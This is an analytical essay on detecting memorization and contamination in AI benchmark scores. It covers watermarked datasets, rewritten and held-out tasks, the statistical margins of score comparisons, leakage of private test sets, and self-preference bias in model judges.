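Developers of closed models often don't offer the access that the middle three rows require. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proposes a mark that testers can detect without that access. The mark is a secret selection of word pairs, and the tester checks whether those pairs stand out in text the model generates. For any model and training method, the guarantee covers false alarms but not misses.

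Otherwise, the developer has to run the test or let somebody else do it. For watermarked questions, Anthropic could send the model's predictions to the benchmark's owner without releasing the model or learning the key. The owner would have to trust that the predictions came from the right model, but would not have to rely on a Claude model's judgment. STAMP is more awkward because the owner must show the developer the private versions, which lose their value if they end up in later training data.

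No one can add these marks to SWE-bench Verified now that its issues and fixes are public. On a future benchmark, such marks would give one result for the whole set of questions or a large part of it, so Anthropic would still need an auditor to decide which problems to remove.

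## Regenerated and held-out tasks

Another way to find out how much a model relies on memory is to give it tasks whose answers it can't have seen. Nobody then has to judge where an answer came from. If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, the expected drop in the score is:

```
points lost = m × (1 − q)
```

Here m is the share of the original tasks that the model solves from memory, and q is the share of those that it could have solved without memorization. In the earlier invented benchmark, the model had memorized 20% of the problems. If it could have solved 80% of those without memorization, memorization adds 4 points to its score. If it could have solved only 20% of them, memorization adds 16 points. The drop on new tasks depends on both m and q, but even a perfect auditor could measure only m.

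An evaluator can get regenerated or held-out tasks by altering old items until the answers change, by using material published after the model's training data ends, or by keeping a set of tasks private.

### The CharXiv test

The 100 rewritten CharXiv items described earlier are an example of the first method. Mythos Preview scored higher on them than on the originals, although most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs were in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored higher on the rewritten items. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably did not meaningfully raise Mythos Preview's score.

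The direction of the result is reassuring, but 100 items is a small sample. Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the full benchmark without tools. For two independent samples of 100 questions with scores near that level, the standard error of the difference is:

```
√(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points
```

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 10 points either way. The real margin is probably smaller because the samples are paired, with each altered item matched to its original. Items that a model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, cancel out. Only b, the number it gets right in the original version alone, and c, the number it gets right in the altered version alone, affect the comparison:

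```
difference = (c − b) / n
standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n
```

With independent samples, about 24 of the 100 results would differ. If only 10 differ, six in favor of the altered version and four against, the difference is 2 points and the margin of error shrinks to about 6 points. Anthropic published the scores but not how many results differed in each direction, so readers can't calculate the actual margin.

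A moderate memorization effect could fall within even a 6-point margin. A model that had memorized 30% of the answers, and could have solved 80% of those items anyway, would gain 6 points from memory. If altering the items turned 8% of its answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, an evaluator would need about 210 pairs of original and altered items for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point loss.

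The altered items may also have been slightly easier, which would explain why all three models did better on them. If they were 4 points easier and memorization raised a model's score on the original items by 3 points, the model would still score 1 point higher on the altered items. Testing a model that hadn't trained on CharXiv would show the difference in difficulty, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro may have trained on it too.

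Anthropic could also count how often Mythos Preview gave the original answer to an altered question. A model might do this occasionally by misreading the question, but frequent matches would suggest memorization, even if the two versions differed in difficulty.

None of this would detect an advantage from training on the papers the charts came from. A paper's text may describe both the second-highest and second-lowest lines in a chart, and a model that has memorized the text could answer either version of the question.

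### Altering a coding task

Anthropic reports no similar test for SWE-bench, where it would be harder to do. In the invented example about web addresses, the gold patch returns `n-` followed by seven characters of a checksum. An altered issue could ask instead for an eight-digit number, still derived from the title, so a model that recited the gold patch would fail. The evaluator would have to write new tests and confirm that the old patch fails them and a correct one passes.

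A model that had memorized the original fix would still have an advantage on this variant, because the original fix shows which function to change and that a checksum works. The drop in the model's score would therefore be a minimum estimate of the effect of memorization.

The work is feasible for a large lab. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent about two hours per task settling doubts about existing tasks. Writing a variant with its tests would probably take longer, but at six hours each, 100 variants would take 600 hours, half the time a person would need to read all of Mythos Preview's patches.

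### Matching difficulty

A model may score lower on new tasks only because they are harder. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Version 4.0 replaced the old command-line tasks with harder ones, so the drop is not evidence of memorization.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI took more care over this when they built GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new arithmetic word problems modeled on GSM8K. They checked that the two sets were similar in how many problems people solved, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Several model families scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points, but the strongest models showed little or no drop. Today's models solve nearly all such problems, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

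Some benchmarks are too hard for ordinary people to provide that check, so evaluators can compare the same model's scores on the old and new tasks, provided it has seen neither. ArXivMath takes research problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026, scored 64.8% on 71 problems from March and April and 66.0% on 49 problems from June. The two sets were about equally hard for that model, although with so few problems the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 17 points.

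The most reliable way to make private tasks comparable in difficulty to public ones is to write all the tasks first and choose at random which ones to publish. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets is then due to chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large it is likely to be. This only works for a new benchmark.

Sometimes nobody can write enough comparable items, as Anthropic found with MMMU-Pro.

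### Tasks newer than the training data

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad took place on July 15 and 16, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026. The model therefore could not have memorized the solutions, though it may have seen similar problems. It scored 42 out of 42, and the threshold for a gold medal was 29.

Tasks like these don't stay new for long. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the June ArXivMath problems because they were newer than its training data, and the model scored 90.8%. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported 91.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the same 49 problems, but the papers behind the problems might already have been in that model's training data. The two scores differ by about a quarter of one problem.

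Training data also does not always end on a sharp date. Anthropic says the 2026 USA olympiad took place after "almost all" of Mythos 5's training data was collected. The material may also be older than its publication date, since mathematicians often present a result in talks before posting the paper.

### New coding benchmarks

DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, so there was no public fix to memorize. FrontierCode 1.1 has 150 tasks based on real pull requests and also grades the quality of the code. The table gives the percentages Anthropic published in July 2026.

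| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 72.7 | 47.5 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose by 10.0 points on Pro and 9.8 on DeepSWE. If memorized fixes had produced most of the gain on Pro, the gain on DeepSWE should have been much smaller. This comparison is good evidence that Opus 5 is the better programmer, and it doesn't rely on an auditor. It doesn't show how many of the fixes on Pro both models had memorized.

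Opus 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on Pro but trails it by 3.9 on DeepSWE. That 18.5-point swing has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Claude models may have memorized more of Pro's fixes or looked up more of them during the test. Pro's many faulty tasks may also have favored them, and the companies may have used different software to run their models.

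Other new tests don't suggest that Claude's lead in coding comes only from memorization. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.9 points on FrontierCode and by 51.8% to 37.3% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. The benchmarks also reward different skills. On FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 scored below the older Fable 5 at high effort, partly because it made small, unrequested changes.

### Public and held-out legal tasks

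Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, has a benchmark with public and private tasks. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) announced the public tasks on May 6. An agent gets a client's documents and a short request, and must produce a document such as a report on the client's contracts. An LLM judge checks the result against a list of criteria, usually several dozen, and the agent passes the task only if the result meets every criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a private held-out set that mirrors the public set's practice areas and mix of tasks.

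| Model | Public tasks passed | Held-out tasks passed | Who ran the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 10.4% | Harvey |
| Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.7% | Harvey |
| Fable 5.1 | 19.1% | 16.7% | Artificial Analysis |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the public score rose by 14 points and the held-out score by 1.3. Memorization would produce this pattern. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, the month Harvey published the tasks, so it may include both the tasks and their grading criteria.

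However, the held-out set has only 120 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). If Harvey used the same 120, the gain amounts to about a task and a half, with a margin of error of up to 8 points either way. Harvey (2026) called Opus 5's score "a meaningful step up" when it announced that customers could use the model, which overstates so small a difference. But 14 points is outside the margin of error, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the public and held-out gains.

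That reason could be how the two companies ran the tests. Anthropic ran the public tasks in its own software, which gave the model two tools, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Harvey's software has six tools, and the company averages the verdicts of judges from several model families. Anthropic also fixed its grading process between the two public scores, and estimates that the fix added between half a point and one point.

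Small differences like these matter more than usual because one failed criterion fails the whole task. The median public task has 56 criteria. A model that independently met each criterion with 97% probability would pass 18% of such tasks. At 98%, it would pass 32%. A slightly more lenient judge could therefore raise the score substantially.

Opus 5 met 93.7% of the individual criteria on the public tasks and 94.1% on the held-out ones. These similar rates don't rule out memorization. If memorization let the model meet all the criteria instead of 95% of them on 12% of the tasks, the share of tasks passed would rise by 12 points, but the share of criteria met would rise by only 0.6 points.

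The results for Fable 5.1 are better evidence against memorization. Its training data may extend into June, so it had at least as much opportunity to learn the public tasks as Opus 5 did, yet it scored 4.5 points lower on them.

The held-out set also had faults. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) notes that Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible. Opus 5 would then have passed about 14 of the remaining 103, or 13.6%, still well below its public score.

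Later results show how much the testing method can matter. Vals AI and the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis both use the corrected private set of 120 tasks, but with different software and judges. Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented claim.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 11.9 |
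| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 8.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | −2.2 |

Qwen 4 Max's two scores both come from private tasks, yet they differ by as much as Opus 5's public and held-out scores. The size of Opus 5's gap is therefore not good evidence of memorization.

Harvey could settle much of this by running Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on 120 randomly chosen public tasks, with the same software and judges as for the held-out set. Opus 4.7 cost Harvey about $51 per task, so the 240 runs would cost roughly $12,000 at that price. If Opus 5's gain were again much larger on the public tasks, memorization would be the most likely explanation.

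### How private sets leak

Private tasks are useful even when a developer openly trains on the public ones. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic wrongly stated in the first version of the model card that it had used only the training set, and included a chart of scores on the public test set. It later corrected the statement and replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, which were the only meaningful scores it could report because it had not trained on that set.

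But evaluators can't test a closed model without sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Vals AI's leaderboard for the legal benchmark lists 44 models, so many companies could have seen the private documents and instructions. The grading criteria go to that benchmark's judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so OpenAI and Anthropic may receive those too. Developers often promise not to train on business customers' data, but outsiders can't check.

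A private set can also lose value without any leak if a developer tests many versions of a model on it and releases the one that scores best. On 120 tasks with a pass rate of about 12%, the score has a standard deviation of about 3 points from chance. If ten equally good versions vary independently by that much, the best will score about 4.6 points above their average, which is more than three times Opus 5's gain on the held-out legal tasks.

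SWE-Bench Pro's held-out tasks come from open-source projects, so a model may have trained on the fixes even though the tasks are unpublished. The same could be true of FrontierCode. Pro's tasks from startups' private code would better test whether Mythos Preview's gains depend on memorized fixes, but the model's card reports results only for the public tasks.

### Bias in writing and grading new tasks

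People altered the CharXiv items, but a lab building a larger set would be tempted to have its own model write the variants, which could bring back family bias. A Claude model might phrase questions in ways that are easier for other Claude models to follow. Reviewing only the variants that the tested model failed would add another bias. Suppose the model solves 100 of 120 variants, and staff review the 20 failures and discard eight as ambiguous. The score rises from 83.3% to 89.3%, even though the solved variants may include just as many ambiguous ones.

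Corrections to existing benchmarks carry the same risk. Experts working for Anthropic rewrote 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, to fix unclear wording and errors. Anthropic also corrected some reference answers in RiemannBench, where each of the 25 problems is worth 4 points. The corrections may all have been right, but if staff found the errors by reviewing a Claude model's wrong answers, they would have missed errors that hurt only other companies' models. Checking a random sample of items, including ones the model got right, would avoid this.

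New tasks don't remove any preference that model judges have for answers from their own family. Two of the three judges for Opus 5's olympiad proofs were Claude models, and another model had written the marking scheme. Anthropic counted a proof as correct only if all three judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24, four for each of six problems. Human experts then graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks. Anthropic had chosen those six proofs in advance, so it could not pick the most convincing ones after seeing the results.

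For the legal tasks, Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports "minimal self-preference" among them. Anthropic has sometimes replaced another company's judge with one of its own models. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, it replaced the original judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.7.

A program can grade a task whose result is a change in data. AutomationBench puts an agent in a simulated company and checks whether it made the right changes to the company's records. On the benchmark's private tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 17.0% and Opus 5 scored 26.0%. These scores are stronger evidence of progress on unseen office work than the legal scores, because the tasks are unpublished and no judge model grades them.
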